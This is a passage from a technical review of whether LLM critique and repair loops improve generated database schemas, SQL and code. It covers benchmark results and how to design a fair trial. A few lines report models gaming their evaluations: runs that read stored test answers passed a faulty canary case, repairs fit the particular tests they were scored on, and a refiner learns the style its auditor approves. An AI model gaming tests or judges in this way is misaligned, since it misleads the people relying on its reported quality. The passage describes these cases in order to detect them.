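One comparison comes close to controlling for token use. MARS without worked examples used fewer tokens than Miffie with them, and scored 0.499 to Miffie's 0.381. On this task, MARS's staged design with coded checks used tokens more efficiently than Miffie's repeated review by a model.

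In the hospital study, step-by-step reasoning helped schemas meet three more checklist items per schema for an extra 5.7 cents, or roughly 2 cents an item. Adding the verifier and correction helped them meet another 1.7 items for 14.6 cents, or roughly 9 cents an item. Both amounts are trivial beside the cost of an hour of a designer's time, so price is a poor reason to reject the verifier. A better reason is that so many completeness items still fail that a person has to go through the requirements again anyway.

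The strength of the single prompt matters as much as the budget. Chakrabarti and colleagues wanted to include SchemaAgent in their SchemaBridge tests but could not get the released system to run in their environment, so they compared only its single-call prompts, on three open-weight models. For DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, moving from one worked example to several raised table F1 from 0.41 to 0.60. That gain is far larger than SchemaAgent's four points, and it brought the small model level on tables with GPT-5.4-mini using a plain prompt. The other two models gained only one or two points. Some of the benefit may come from copying the reference schemas' naming habits, but a loop's advantage over a badly chosen prompt could be just as superficial.

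Miffie's results show the same problem on a smaller scale. Jo and colleagues report that Miffie removed roughly 1.2 times as many defects as a plain prompt that didn't define the normal forms, and 1.12 times as many as its own detailed prompt without verification. A good part of the reported improvement therefore came from writing better instructions, which adds no work for each schema.

### Who or what did the scoring

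The four experiments also differ in how easily a mistake could go unnoticed in their scoring. For SchemaAgent, Wang and colleagues matched schemas against references automatically and checked the matching by hand on 20 cases. Automatic matching penalises valid alternatives from both the loop and the single prompt, so it would distort the comparison only if one of them happened to choose the reference's names and structure more often.

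People scored the hospital schemas, so an unusual but correct design could earn full marks. Félix and colleagues don't say whether the evaluators knew which prompt had produced each design, and many checklist items leave room for judgement, such as whether the model could absorb "anticipated domain changes". An evaluator who expected the verifier to help could have scored its output generously on a few items, which matters because the verifier's whole gain was five items.

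Miffie's measure counts only how many planted defects are removed. A revision that lost data or split a sound table would not lower the score. This is a serious omission for a loop, because each extra revision is another chance to do damage. On the hardest of three test schemas, which has 14 tables, Jo and colleagues noticed that the drafting model sometimes failed to define primary keys. A few lines of code can find a missing primary key without a second model.

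DNBench has the strongest scoring, because code does most of it. But Koh and colleagues built both the benchmark and MARS, the system that does best on it. MARS's steps also closely follow the benchmark's: find the dependencies, name the violated normal forms, split the tables and explain the result. MARS might do less well on tables from an outside team.

None of the four experiments tests the finished schemas by loading rows and checking query results, which is the most direct way to expose the shop's lost price.

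### The results side by side

In this table, "without the critic" means the same system with its review or verification switched off. Scores in different rows use different scales.

| System and measure | Single pass | Full system | Without the critic | Cost of the full system | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SchemaAgent, whole schemas correct | 5.56%; best prompt 6.67% | 7.78% | 7.78% | 4 times a step-by-step prompt | Lead of one or two schemas |
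| SchemaAgent, table F1 | About 85% | 89.06% | 88.19% | As above | Valid alternatives count as errors |
| Miffie, defects removed out of 15 | 12.50 | 13.95 | 12.50 | Not reported | Mostly one schema; new damage not counted |
| Miffie on DNBench | 0.248; with examples 0.293 | 0.288; with examples 0.381 | Not tested | More than one call | One model in both roles |
| MARS on DNBench | 0.248; with examples 0.293 | 0.499 | 0.419 | About 5 calls | Leaves 37% of defective tables unsplit |
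| GPT-5.1 hospital schemas, checklist items met | 47.4%; step by step 59.0% | 65.4% | 59.0% | 7.3 times a one-shot prompt | Three documents |

The MARS row deserves the most weight because its results come from over a thousand tables and were scored largely by code. They support working out the dependencies in a separate step and checking the result mechanically. The evidence for adding a model critic comes mainly from Miffie's single advertising schema and from five checklist items.

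### Whether stronger models would change the answer

The strongest model in these four experiments is GPT-5.1, which wrote schemas for only three documents. SchemaAgent's comparison used GPT-4o, Miffie's used GPT-4 and o1-mini, and MARS used open-weight models with at most 70 billion parameters. SchemaBridge tested the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, but only in a single pass.

At least in the Gemma 3 family, using a bigger model did not make MARS's staged process unnecessary. MARS scored 0.305 with 4 billion parameters, 0.378 with 12 billion and 0.454 with 27 billion. Its lead over a single prompt grew from 0.13 at 12 billion to 0.29 at 27 billion, partly because the 27-billion model did worse than the 12-billion model with a single prompt.

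A leading model of late 2026 may already work through the dependencies before it writes any DDL, as MARS forces weaker models to do, in which case separate calls for those steps would add less. But it should also be a better auditor, which would make the audit more useful. Results from GPT-4o or a 30-billion-parameter model don't show which effect is larger. The coded checks are the part of MARS most likely to stay useful, since they take almost no compute and can catch the occasional mistakes that a stronger architect can still make.

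## What loops achieve on queries, code and design documents

Experiments on database queries, programs and reasoning problems cover far more models than the schema studies do. Some also compare loops with a single agent or a series of independent attempts on a similar budget, which the schema studies do not. The results depend heavily on whether the criticism comes from the same model, from another agent or from running the query or program.

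### The same model looks again

LLMs often make their answers worse when they revise them without new information. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) had 29 open-weight models revise their answers to three kinds of problem. Always accepting the revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task: 20 of 28 for yes-or-no questions about a passage, 10 of 28 for school arithmetic and 9 of 26 for questions about cause and effect.

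The same arithmetic applies here as to a round of schema auditing, so the outcome depends heavily on how many first answers are right. In two of Zhang's results below, the recovery rate is the share of wrong answers that the revision fixes, and the harm rate is the share of right answers that it spoils:

| | Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | Llama-3.1-70B, yes-or-no questions |
|---|---|---|
| First answers right | 17.4% | 89.3% |
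| Recovery rate | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| Harm rate | 19.1% | 5.4% |
| Change in accuracy | +25.5 points | −1.1 points |

The larger model changed a much smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones than the smaller model did, and it corrected the same share of its wrong answers. Its accuracy still fell because it had so few wrong answers to correct.

The wording of the revision prompt also matters. Zhang tested five revision prompts on 11 models, using the yes-or-no questions, and all five lowered average accuracy. A neutral prompt lowered it least, and prompts that pushed the model to change its answer introduced more errors than they corrected.

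A revision step can also leave accuracy unchanged. OLMo-3-7B got 533 of 1,319 arithmetic problems right both before and after its review, and no answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The review kept the original answer in 869 cases, and the surrounding code kept it by default in another 432. A builder who looked only at the final score wouldn't know that the review had corrected nothing.

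Newer models do better on some tasks. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five models on several benchmarks and found the largest gains on tasks whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. One such task was to choose true or false for each variable so that a logical formula holds. Self-correction raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 75.6% to 93.6% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 97% to 100%. Revision spoiled at most 2.1% of the answers on this task, compared with up to 13.3% on others.

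The gains were smaller elsewhere, especially for the strongest model. On difficult reasoning problems, Gemini 3 Pro improved only from 80.9% to 82.3%. In a word game where many moves are reasonable, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue about 99% of the time and scored slightly worse. Stav and colleagues didn't compare revision with extra independent attempts, so some of the gains may come simply from using more computation.

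These results narrow a disagreement that began in 2023, when *Self-Refine* reported large gains from self-feedback but Huang and colleagues found that models often failed to improve their reasoning without outside feedback. In 2024, a review by Kamoi and colleagues argued that many positive results came from unfair comparisons or impractical set-ups. Some experiments, for example, had used the correct answers to guide the revision. The 2026 results support Huang's warning for many open-weight models but also show that self-correction can work when the model can check its answer reliably.

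This is less encouraging for schemas than it sounds, because ordinary code already checks the parts of a schema that are as easy to check as a logical formula.

### A checklist built from past mistakes

A model can review its own work better if it has a checklist of mistakes to look for. *MAGIC* (Askari, Poelitz and Tang, 2025) generates such a checklist for SQL queries automatically. It starts from training questions that DIN-SQL, an existing system based on GPT-4, answered wrongly. One agent compares the wrong query with the correct one and explains the mistake. A second agent revises the query using only that explanation, and a manager agent runs the revised query to check it. The manager then merges the explanations that led to successful revisions, ten at a time, into a guideline for future reviews.

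Askari and colleagues then tested this guideline and two written by human experts on BIRD, a benchmark of questions about real databases. The figures are the percentage of queries that returned the right result:

| Guideline | Revise only wrong queries | Revise only queries that fail to run | Revise every query |
|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | 56.52 | 56.52 | 56.52 |
| Experts' guideline from DIN-SQL | 57.76 | 56.98 | 55.80 |
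| Experts' guideline from MAC-SQL | 56.60 | 56.58 | 46.14 |
| MAGIC | 59.13 | 57.32 | 58.55 |

The scores in the first results column require an answer key, so a live system can't achieve them. The last column is the realistic test of routine review, and there both human-written guidelines made the results worse. MAC-SQL's guideline lowered the score by more than ten points, probably because it was written for queries that fail to run. The model evidently tried to fix queries that already worked and often broke them.

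MAGIC gained two points when it reviewed every query, while a vote among 20 separately generated queries gained 0.65. The gain is small and came from an older model, but the method suits schema work. A builder who records the findings that clients confirmed and the objections they rejected could turn them into an auditor's checklist after a few dozen projects. The builder should test the checklist on sound schemas before using it, since the MAC-SQL result shows how much harm a sensible-looking guideline can do.

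### Another agent as critic

Systems that add a separate critic usually make other changes too. *SQLGenie*, which Ghosh, Jain and Yenigalla (2025) built at Amazon, has agents that plan a query, write it and criticise it. On about 2,460 internal questions it answered 84.6% correctly, compared with 63.1% for the best single call, which used Claude 3.7. It took 48.7 seconds per query instead of 14.4.

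The system also looks up business terms in internal documents, removes irrelevant columns from the prompt and corrects misspelled search values. Ghosh and colleagues didn't measure the critic's share of the gain. A faster version reuses verified past queries when it finds a close match and otherwise uses the planner and critic. It scored 81.5% in 13.9 seconds, keeping most of the lead without sending every query to the critic.

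SQLGenie also stores new queries as examples for later ones once the critic approves them, so the system can copy any mistake the critic misses into later queries. A schema library built from auditor-approved designs would have the same problem. For example, an error in a Product table could spread to every shop database that reuses it.

Software architecture documents are more like schemas than queries are, because nobody can run a document to see whether it is right. *Bridging Requirements and Architecture* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses four agents to analyse the requirements, model the system, write the design and evaluate it. The evaluator checks intermediate documents against the requirements and sends problems back to the other agents. Across ten case studies, the system produced more complete and modular designs than MetaGPT, another multi-agent system, and industry architects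 judged its designs favourably.

Li and colleagues didn't compare the system with a single model call or with a version without the evaluator, so the experiment can't show whether criticism improved the documents. Their completeness measure covers items such as components and interfaces, so it can't show whether a design matches what the client wants. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 did better than DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 in most tests.

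### One agent with the same budget

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, controlled for the extra computation. They gave a single agent and five multi-agent designs the same limit on thinking tokens, which are the tokens a model spends on reasoning before it answers. The questions required several linked facts. These are the average scores over four models and two sets of questions:

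| Design | 100 thinking tokens | 500 thinking tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 29.0% | 39.0% |
| Steps passed from agent to agent | 36.4% | 37.6% |
| Two agents that debate | 37.0% | 38.0% |
| Separate roles, including a skeptic | 36.3% | 36.5% |

With a budget of 100 tokens, the models barely reasoned, and the multi-agent designs did better than the single agent. At every larger budget, the single agent was the best or statistically tied with the best. The exceptions in the raw scores mostly involve Gemini, whose budget setting Tran and Kiela found unreliable. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 66% with debate and 60% alone on one set of questions, but that model can do more reasoning over several calls than in a single call with the same nominal limit.

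Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason. Let Y be the right answer, C everything the single agent can read, and M a message that another agent writes from C. Then:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Here *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary of the requirements can't reveal more about the right schema than the requirements do. The inequality applies to an ideal reader, but real models overlook things in long or confusing texts, so splitting the work can still help when a single agent uses its context badly.

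The inequality also doesn't cover information from outside C, such as an error message from the database or an old invoice.

### Letting the database report the error

The best recent evidence on SQL comes from an astronomical database with 25 tables and 304 columns. Estévez, Espejo-Moreira and colleagues (2026), in *Querying an astronomical database using large language models*, tested 13 models on 52 questions, running each question ten times. Their system revises a query once, and only if the database returns an error or the query takes more than two minutes. These are the shares of queries that returned exactly the right rows, before and after adding that step to direct generation:

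| Model | Simple (32 questions) | Medium (10) | Hard (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84% → 94% | 25% → 40% | 40% → 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% → 88% | 40% → 50% | 20% → 20% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% → 93% | 30% → 40% | 40% → 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81% → 86% | 36% → 42% | 16% → 36% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 75% → 78% | 20% → 21% | 19% → 33% |

No model's average row score fell at any level of difficulty, because the system revises only queries that fail to run. Those queries had no correct result that a revision could make wrong, so the harm rate is zero.

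The repair step was also good value. Weighted by the number of questions, it raised Claude Opus 4.6 from about 33.5 right answers out of 52 to 38.8, for an extra 13 cents on the whole test. A staged version, which selects tables, rates the difficulty, plans and then writes, reached 39.1 without repair, for an extra $1.36. Combining the two gave 41.3, so the stages still helped, but error-triggered repair is the better first addition when money is short.

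This kind of repair can't catch a query that runs but returns the wrong rows. Estévez and colleagues found that such errors remained, including confusion between similar column names and misunderstandings of the question. A schema loop would miss the shop's misplaced price in the same way.

Program tests can detect wrong results as well as crashes. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) gave seven models up to four chances to repair failed programs using error messages from the tests. Pass rates rose by 4.9 to 17.1 percentage points on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, and by 16 to 30 points on a second set. Most of the gain came from the first two repairs.

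On HumanEval, the models eventually fixed about 77% of errors involving an undefined name, but only about 45% of logic errors, where the program ran but gave a wrong result, even with a failing test to show the problem. The wrong order total in the shop is a logic error.

The largest gains may overstate the benefit of repair. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained the most on HumanEval, but its first attempts scored low partly because its reasoning text interfered with code extraction. The same tests also supplied the error messages and decided the final score, so a repair could pass by fitting those particular cases.

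### Repair the draft or start again

A repair loop gets more attempts than a single pass, and some of its gain would come from any retry. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, separated the two effects with a kind of placebo. When a program failed its tests, the model either received the original task again, with no sign that it had failed, or saw its failed program along with one of three kinds of feedback. Each task allowed up to eight retries and stopped at the first success. The models came from the Qwen2.5-Coder family, and the scores are for 378 programming tasks:

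| | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt only | 56.6% | 59.8% | 70.9% |
| Start again from the task | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Failed program and a notice that it is wrong | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| Failed program and test output | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| The same, with written reflection first | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

With test output, the smallest model scored 12.2 points higher than with a single attempt, but 6.1 points lower than when it started again. Starting again also used the fewest tokens. Test output did not measurably improve results over the bare notice at any model size.

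Verma attributes this to anchoring, in which a model that sees its failed program tends to write it again. When models were shown the old program, between 33% and 68% of retries were nearly identical to it, compared with 2% to 14% of fresh attempts. The penalty was smaller for models whose first attempts were better, and the result also held for models from a second family.

Stronger models seem to make better use of feedback. On HumanEval, Arimbur compared up to five attempts with repair against five independent attempts. Llama 3.1 8B did slightly better with independent attempts (79.9% against 76.8%), Llama 3.3 70B did slightly better with repair (93.3% against 90.9%, a difference of only four problems), and Qwen3 32B tied. Feedback wasn't the only difference, because only the repair attempts used a setting that removes most randomness.

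Arimbur reports that repair used fewer tokens than independent runs, with 112,000 against 231,000 for the 70-billion-parameter model. But the independent runs appear to have generated all five programs for every problem, even after one had passed. By a rough estimate, stopping at the first success would have cut their total to about 70,000 tokens, less than repair used. So although the experiment is good evidence that capable models can repair code, it is poor evidence that repair uses fewer tokens than trying again.

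Both experiments use models much weaker than the best of late 2026, and the anchoring penalty may have disappeared on better models. If two repairs have left the same defect in place, a schema builder should be able to start a fresh draft, using a new architect call that is given the requirements and the confirmed findings but not the old DDL. The new draft may avoid an assumption that a patch would preserve.

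### When every test passes

*SPECDB* (Lou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the most ambitious database project in this group, a system that generates the database software itself. The system builds a custom relational database from components modelled on nine existing products. For each component, one agent writes the code, a second writes and runs tests, and a third connects the component to the rest. The main experiment used Claude Opus 4.7.

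At the end of construction, all the generated tests passed, but the database still failed under a realistic workload. Lou and colleagues then ran it against TPC-C, a standard benchmark that simulates a wholesaler's orders, payments and deliveries. Many of the remaining bugs involved several users changing the same data at once, which tests of individual parts had missed. After repeated repairs, the database completed an hour of the workload without errors and handled 130 new orders a minute, compared with 128 for PostgreSQL. (The benchmark includes simulated typing and thinking time, which limits throughput, so the tie says little about which is faster.)

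Running the workload also settled questions that a model's opinion could not have. The agent tried 11 techniques borrowed from established databases, and Lou and colleagues list four that it rejected after measuring their effects. One, a way of handling conflicting updates, caused about 50 aborted transactions in half an hour, and another slowed stock checks by 18%. A reviewer reading the code could easily have approved both because well-known products use them.

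Even so, the agent sometimes got stuck on a wrong explanation. SpecDB reports the problem to a person if the same error persists at the same level after three serious attempts, which happened once, on the stock checks. Lou and colleagues also warn that nothing guarantees correct results for queries outside the benchmark. The project did not include a single pass for comparison, so it shows what a demanding workload can expose but not how much of the final quality came from having several agents.

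### What carries over to schemas

The error-triggered repair that worked for SQL should transfer almost unchanged, because DDL also runs in a database and returns the same kinds of message. Other signals have a counterpart for schemas, but someone has to supply it:

| Signal for queries and code | Counterpart for a schema | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax error or unknown name | DDL fails to load | The database |
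| Failed test | Order 1 totals 24.00 instead of 20.00 | The client, from an old invoice |
| Realistic workload | A year of past orders, replayed with their price changes | The builder, from the client's records |
| Known correct result for a question | The same result from the new schema | Someone who knows the old data |

The last three are hard to automate. A programming benchmark comes with tests, but someone has to write the tests for a new schema from its requirements. SpecDB's results are another reason not to rely on a model to write them.

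The same gap limits the case for independent drafts. Repeated attempts work on programming problems because tests can identify the one good attempt among several bad ones. If five drafts of the shop's schema put the price in Product and one put it in OrderLine, all six would load, but the builder could identify the right one by checking them against a single invoice from before a price change. Without such an invoice, the builder has no evidence for choosing between the drafts.

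The measured rates don't transfer to schema design. A schema has dozens of columns and links, each of which can be right or wrong, so a revision may fix one and spoil another. Tests with yes-or-no questions can't show this. Several schemas can also be correct at once, and changing one valid design into another takes effort without improving anything. The equal-budget results are a good reason not to assume that more roles produce better designs, but their questions had short answers that fitted within one agent's reasoning. A schema with hundreds of tables may not fit so easily, and no experiment has yet compared one agent with several on such a schema with equal budgets.

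## Testing whether your own loop helps

Without waiting for that experiment, a team can run a smaller one on its own requirement documents, with the model and prompts it plans to use. One part compares the loop with cheaper ways of producing a schema, and the other tests the auditor separately.

### Documents and hidden tests

The trial needs requirement documents from past projects in the client's original wording, because a tidied version may already answer questions the architect ought to raise. Someone who doesn't write the loop's prompts then prepares acceptance tests for each document, taking the expected results from old invoices and reports where possible. No agent in the loop may see these tests.

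Schemas differ in their tables and names, so each test should be a series of events followed by a question with a known answer. For example, the shop takes its first order, the price of P7 rises, and the question is what the first order's total was. A person or a model translates the events into SQL for each schema, without seeing the expected answer or knowing how the schema was produced. When a test fails, a person checks whether the schema or the translation caused the failure. A document passes only if its schema passes every test.

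The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends much the same precautions in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which is backed by nine countries and the European Union. It advises evaluators to grade all outputs by the same criteria, and notes that keeping questions or answers private reduces the risk that a model has already seen them.

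The team also needs a second set of documents for tuning its prompts, and it should never use those documents in the trial. Wahi tuned the code-quality judge on 15 repositories until it matched 80% of the reference scores, but on the full set of 54 it matched only 51.9%. All documents from one client should go in the same set, because they probably share the same unwritten rules.

One test should be impossible to pass honestly and should not count towards the score, such as a query for each customer's shoe size when no requirement mentions it. If a schema has a column for shoe size, an agent has probably seen the tests. Wahi calls these tests canary cases and discovered their value by accident, when a faulty case in a 47-case contract test treated a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation. Only the runs that had read the stored answers passed it.

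### Five arms

| Arm | What happens |
|---|---|
| Single pass | The architect writes one schema |
| Best of several | The architect writes several schemas independently, and code picks the one that does best on the mechanical checks |
| Plain revision | The refiner is asked to improve the schema but receives no findings |
| Checks with repair | Code reports failed checks, and the refiner repairs them |
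| Full loop | The same checks and repairs, plus an auditor whose findings the refiner must answer |

Every arm uses the same model and the same first draft, which is also one of the candidates in the "best of several" arm. Any difference in results must then come from what happens after that draft.

You can set the budget by running the full loop on about ten tuning documents and counting all the tokens the provider charges for, including hidden reasoning. If the loop uses seven times as many tokens as a single pass, "best of several" gets seven drafts. If input and output tokens have different prices, the budgets should match in money instead. Plain revision gets as many rounds as the full loop. The code that picks the best draft may use only checks that the loop also has, never the hidden tests.

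The architect's prompt should get as much tuning as the auditor's. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that testing a model with a badly suited prompt reveals little about what the model can do.

Five comparisons are worth planning:

| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Best of several against single pass | More attempts, with code choosing |
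| Plain revision against single pass | Asking the model to look again |
| Checks with repair against plain revision | Specific error messages from code |
| Full loop against checks with repair | The auditor's findings and the extra tokens they use |
| Full loop against best of several | Whether the loop is a better use of the same budget |

If the full loop beats a single pass but not "best of several", the team should generate more drafts instead. If the loop does no better than checks with repair, the auditor isn't worth running.

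### A gain of six documents

Suppose that a single pass succeeds on 62 of 100 documents and the full loop on 68. Whether this is good evidence depends on how the results overlap:

| | Loop passes | Loop fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Single pass passes** | 54 | 8 |
| **Single pass fails** | 14 | 24 |

The arms agree on 78 documents, which therefore provide no evidence about which arm is better. The loop gained 14 of the other 22 and lost 8. If it made no real difference, each of those 22 would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss, like the toss of a coin. The exact McNemar test calculates how often 22 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 14 to 8:

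p = 2 × [C(22,14) + C(22,15) + … + C(22,22)] / 2²² = 2 × 600,370 / 4,194,304 ≈ 0.29

C(22,14) is the number of ways to choose 14 documents from 22. A useless loop would produce a split at least this uneven about 29% of the time, so the trial hasn't established a gain. With 22 disagreements, the split would have to be at least 17 to 5 to reach the usual threshold of p < 0.05, since 16 to 6 gives 0.052.

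The trial has not shown that the loop is useless either, because an approximate 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from −3 to +15 percentage points. *Judging the Judges* (2026), which tested ways of reducing bias in judge models, advises reading such a result as "no evidence of effect" at that sample size, not as "no effect".

The 22 disagreements are worth reading individually, whatever the p-value. Both arms began with the same drafts, so the eight losses are schemas that passed before the loop changed them. If most of those losses came from mistaken objections by the auditor, the team can work on reducing such objections.

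### How many documents to collect

The fewer documents there are, the larger a gain has to be before the trial is likely to detect it. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of systems that answer questions about videos, uses a formula that works equally well for schemas:

Smallest detectable gain ≈ 2.80 × √(d / n)

Here n is the number of documents and d is the share on which the two arms disagree. A trial has an 80% chance of detecting a gain of this size at the 5% significance level. With d = 0.22, as in the example:

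| Documents | Smallest detectable gain |
|---|---|
| 20 | 29 points |
| 50 | 19 points |
| 100 | 13 points |
| 200 | 9 points |
| 500 | 6 points |

A trial with 20 documents can therefore reveal a large improvement or a disaster, but little in between. To find the number of documents needed for a particular gain, Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, turns the calculation round:

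n = 7.85 × (d − g²) / g²

With a gain g of 0.06, this gives about 470 documents. Testing the arms on different documents would take about 990 per arm, because some of the difference would come from one arm getting easier documents.

Three common practices make these numbers too optimistic. The first is running several comparisons, because each one adds another chance of a lucky result. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. For the five planned here, this raises the number of documents needed from 470 to about 700. The team should write down its comparisons before it sees any results.

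Forty documents from one retailer are much less informative than forty from different businesses. Kotawala found a similar effect when reanalysing a benchmark with 14 subject areas. Telling one pair of models apart would take 432 questions if the questions were independent, but 13,621 after allowing for how heavily the gap between the models depended on the subject. Running the same document three times helps to measure how much the model's output varies, but the three runs still count as one document.

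An ordinary significance test is valid only if the team fixes the sample size in advance. Checking the p-value after every few documents and stopping when it falls below 0.05 violates this condition.

Few teams have 470 requirement documents with tests, but a team with 50 can still run the trial if it reports the gain with an uncertainty interval. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, lists failure to quantify uncertainty accurately as a common fault in benchmark reports.

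### Planting defects to measure the auditor

The trial can show that a loop failed to help without showing why. To find out whether the auditor is the weak part, the team can give it schemas whose faults are already known. It takes sound schemas, damages half of them and leaves the rest alone. In the shop's schema, the changes could be:

| Planted defect | Change to the sound schema | Consequence |
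|---|---|---|
| Missing foreign key | Remove the link from Orders to Customer | The database accepts orders from customers who don't exist |
| False dependency | Make customer_id unique in Orders | A customer's second order fails |
| Lost history | Move unit_price to Product | A price rise changes old totals |
| Needless split | Move quantity to its own table with the same key | An order line can exist without a quantity |

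Each damaged schema should contain one defect, and a hidden test should confirm that the defect causes the expected failure. A person needs to read the undamaged schemas carefully, because a real fault in one of them would make a correct objection look like a false alarm. All the schemas then go through the same formatter, so that the editing leaves no traces.

The auditor reviews each schema in a new call with the usual requirements and sample rows. The catch rate is the share of damaged schemas it rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of undamaged ones it rejects. The team should also record whether the auditor named the planted defect, because rejecting the lost-price schema over a column name doesn't show that it noticed the missing price.

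Koh and colleagues used four damaged tables for every sound one in DNBench, but a small team does better with equal numbers, because the catch rate and the false-alarm rate both matter. If the auditor rejects 60 of 100 damaged schemas and 5 of 100 sound ones, the 95% intervals are about 50 to 70% for the catch rate and 2 to 11% for the false-alarm rate. That is accurate enough to tell a useful auditor from a useless one, but not to compare defect types, because with 25 schemas of each type the margin is nearly 20 points either way. Even an auditor with no false alarms on 30 sound schemas could still have a false-alarm rate of 10%.

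Planted defects may be easier to spot than the architect's own mistakes, which the auditor's model may tend to accept. You can use the trial to check this at no extra cost. In the example, the single pass produced 38 schemas that failed the hidden tests and 62 that passed, and the auditor can review all 100. If it catches 60% of the planted defects but only 30% of the real failures, the 30% is the better guide to how the loop will perform.

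### Correcting a judge's pass rate

Acceptance tests don't cover everything, so a team may also ask a judge model to approve or reject schemas. The share it approves is not the share that are sound. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that epidemiologists have used since 1978:

True rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

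Sensitivity is 1 minus the judge's false-alarm rate, and specificity is its catch rate. If the judge approves 80% of schemas, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60, the corrected rate is:

(0.80 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.40 / 0.55 ≈ 73%

Counting 1,000 schemas confirms this. About 727 are sound, and the judge approves 691 of them. It also approves 109 of the 273 defective ones, for a total of 800 approvals.

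The corrected figure is less certain than it looks, because the judge's sensitivity and specificity are estimates. The confidence interval that Lee and colleagues propose accounts for this and for the number of schemas judged. If people label 100 sound and 100 defective schemas to measure the judge, and the judge then assesses 100 new ones, the interval runs from about 55% to 88%. Even if the judge assessed an unlimited number of new schemas, the margin would still be about 8 points either way.

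Lee and colleagues also calculate when a judge is worth using, since people could spend the same time assessing the new schemas directly. In this example, having people assess a random 200 of the new schemas would give a margin of about 6 points, smaller than the judge could achieve even with unlimited calls. Under their formula, a judge that is equally accurate on sound and defective work must be right at least 85% of the time to beat direct human assessment. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of answers, and none was good enough. On an easier benchmark, even a small model was good enough.

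Comparing two arms is riskier still, because the judge may not be equally accurate on both. Suppose 70% of schemas are sound in each arm, but the refiner has learned a style that the judge tends to approve. The judge's specificity is 0.60 on single-pass schemas and 0.40 on the loop's, so it approves 78.5% of the single-pass schemas and 84.5% of the loop's. Correcting both approval rates with the single-pass figures gives estimates of 70% and 81%, a false gain of 11 points for the loop.

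Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found an even larger error in real data. On a set of biology questions, one model was 4.8 points more accurate than another. A correction that used the same judge error rates for both models put the more accurate one 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model gave an interval that included zero, but it ran from −64 to +53 points, too wide to be useful.

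The judge was too weak, especially on the first model's answers, where its sensitivity and specificity added up to only 1.09. The formula divides by that sum minus 1, which is 0.09 here, so small errors in the inputs cause very large errors in the result. The sum minus 1 also equals the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate. That difference was small for the reviewers in the BOBA experiment, so the correction would be just as unstable for them.

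A team that uses a judge should therefore have people label a random sample of schemas from each arm, and report the judge's sensitivity and specificity in each arm. Schemas with planted defects can't replace this sample, because the formula assumes the judge makes errors at the same rate on the labelled schemas as on the new ones.

### Blind review and cost

People should also review some schemas for qualities that are hard to test, such as whether the names are clear and every table is needed. Reviewers should have the client's requirements and see the schemas in random order, with comments removed and nothing to show which arm produced each one. The loop's schemas may still be recognisable by their length, so it helps to ask reviewers to guess the arm. If they usually guess right, the review wasn't blind.

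Reviewers also need the option of rating two schemas as equally good. In their study of self-preference, Yang and colleagues had three experts sort 1,000 anonymised answers into groups of equal quality instead of picking a winner from each pair, because a forced choice between near-equals adds noise. The experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.64. A schema team should also report how well its reviewers agree, since they can't settle which arm is better if they disagree with each other.

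Human time usually costs far more than model calls. Yang and colleagues paid $77.81 to have two models score 2,000 answers and estimated that human scoring would have cost $5,000 to $7,500. For a schema team, a useful measure is the cost per accepted schema:

Cost per accepted schema = (model calls + human review) / schemas that pass the hidden tests

Suppose a single pass costs $0.03, the loop costs $0.24 and a person spends $20 worth of time checking each schema. On 100 documents, the single pass costs $2,003 for 62 accepted schemas, or $32.31 each, and the loop costs $2,024 for 68, or $29.76 each. The loop is cheaper per accepted schema in this sample, but the confidence interval for its gain runs from −3 to +15 points, so its true cost could be anywhere from about $26 to $34. The extra model calls add very little compared with that uncertainty. Cost per accepted schema also leaves out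 delays and the cost of repairing a bad schema after release, which a team would need to estimate separately.

### Warning signs in the logs

A loop that stores every version lets the team run the hidden tests on each round's schemas after the trial is over. The results might look like these invented figures:

| Version | Auditor approves | Hidden tests passed | Average number of tables |
|---|---|---|---|
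| First draft | 40% | 62% | 6.1 |
| After one revision | 65% | 68% | 6.8 |
| After two revisions | 82% | 68% | 7.9 |

The auditor approved many more schemas after the second revision than after the first, but the number of tests passed did not rise. The refiner has probably learned what the auditor approves, so the loop should stop after one revision.

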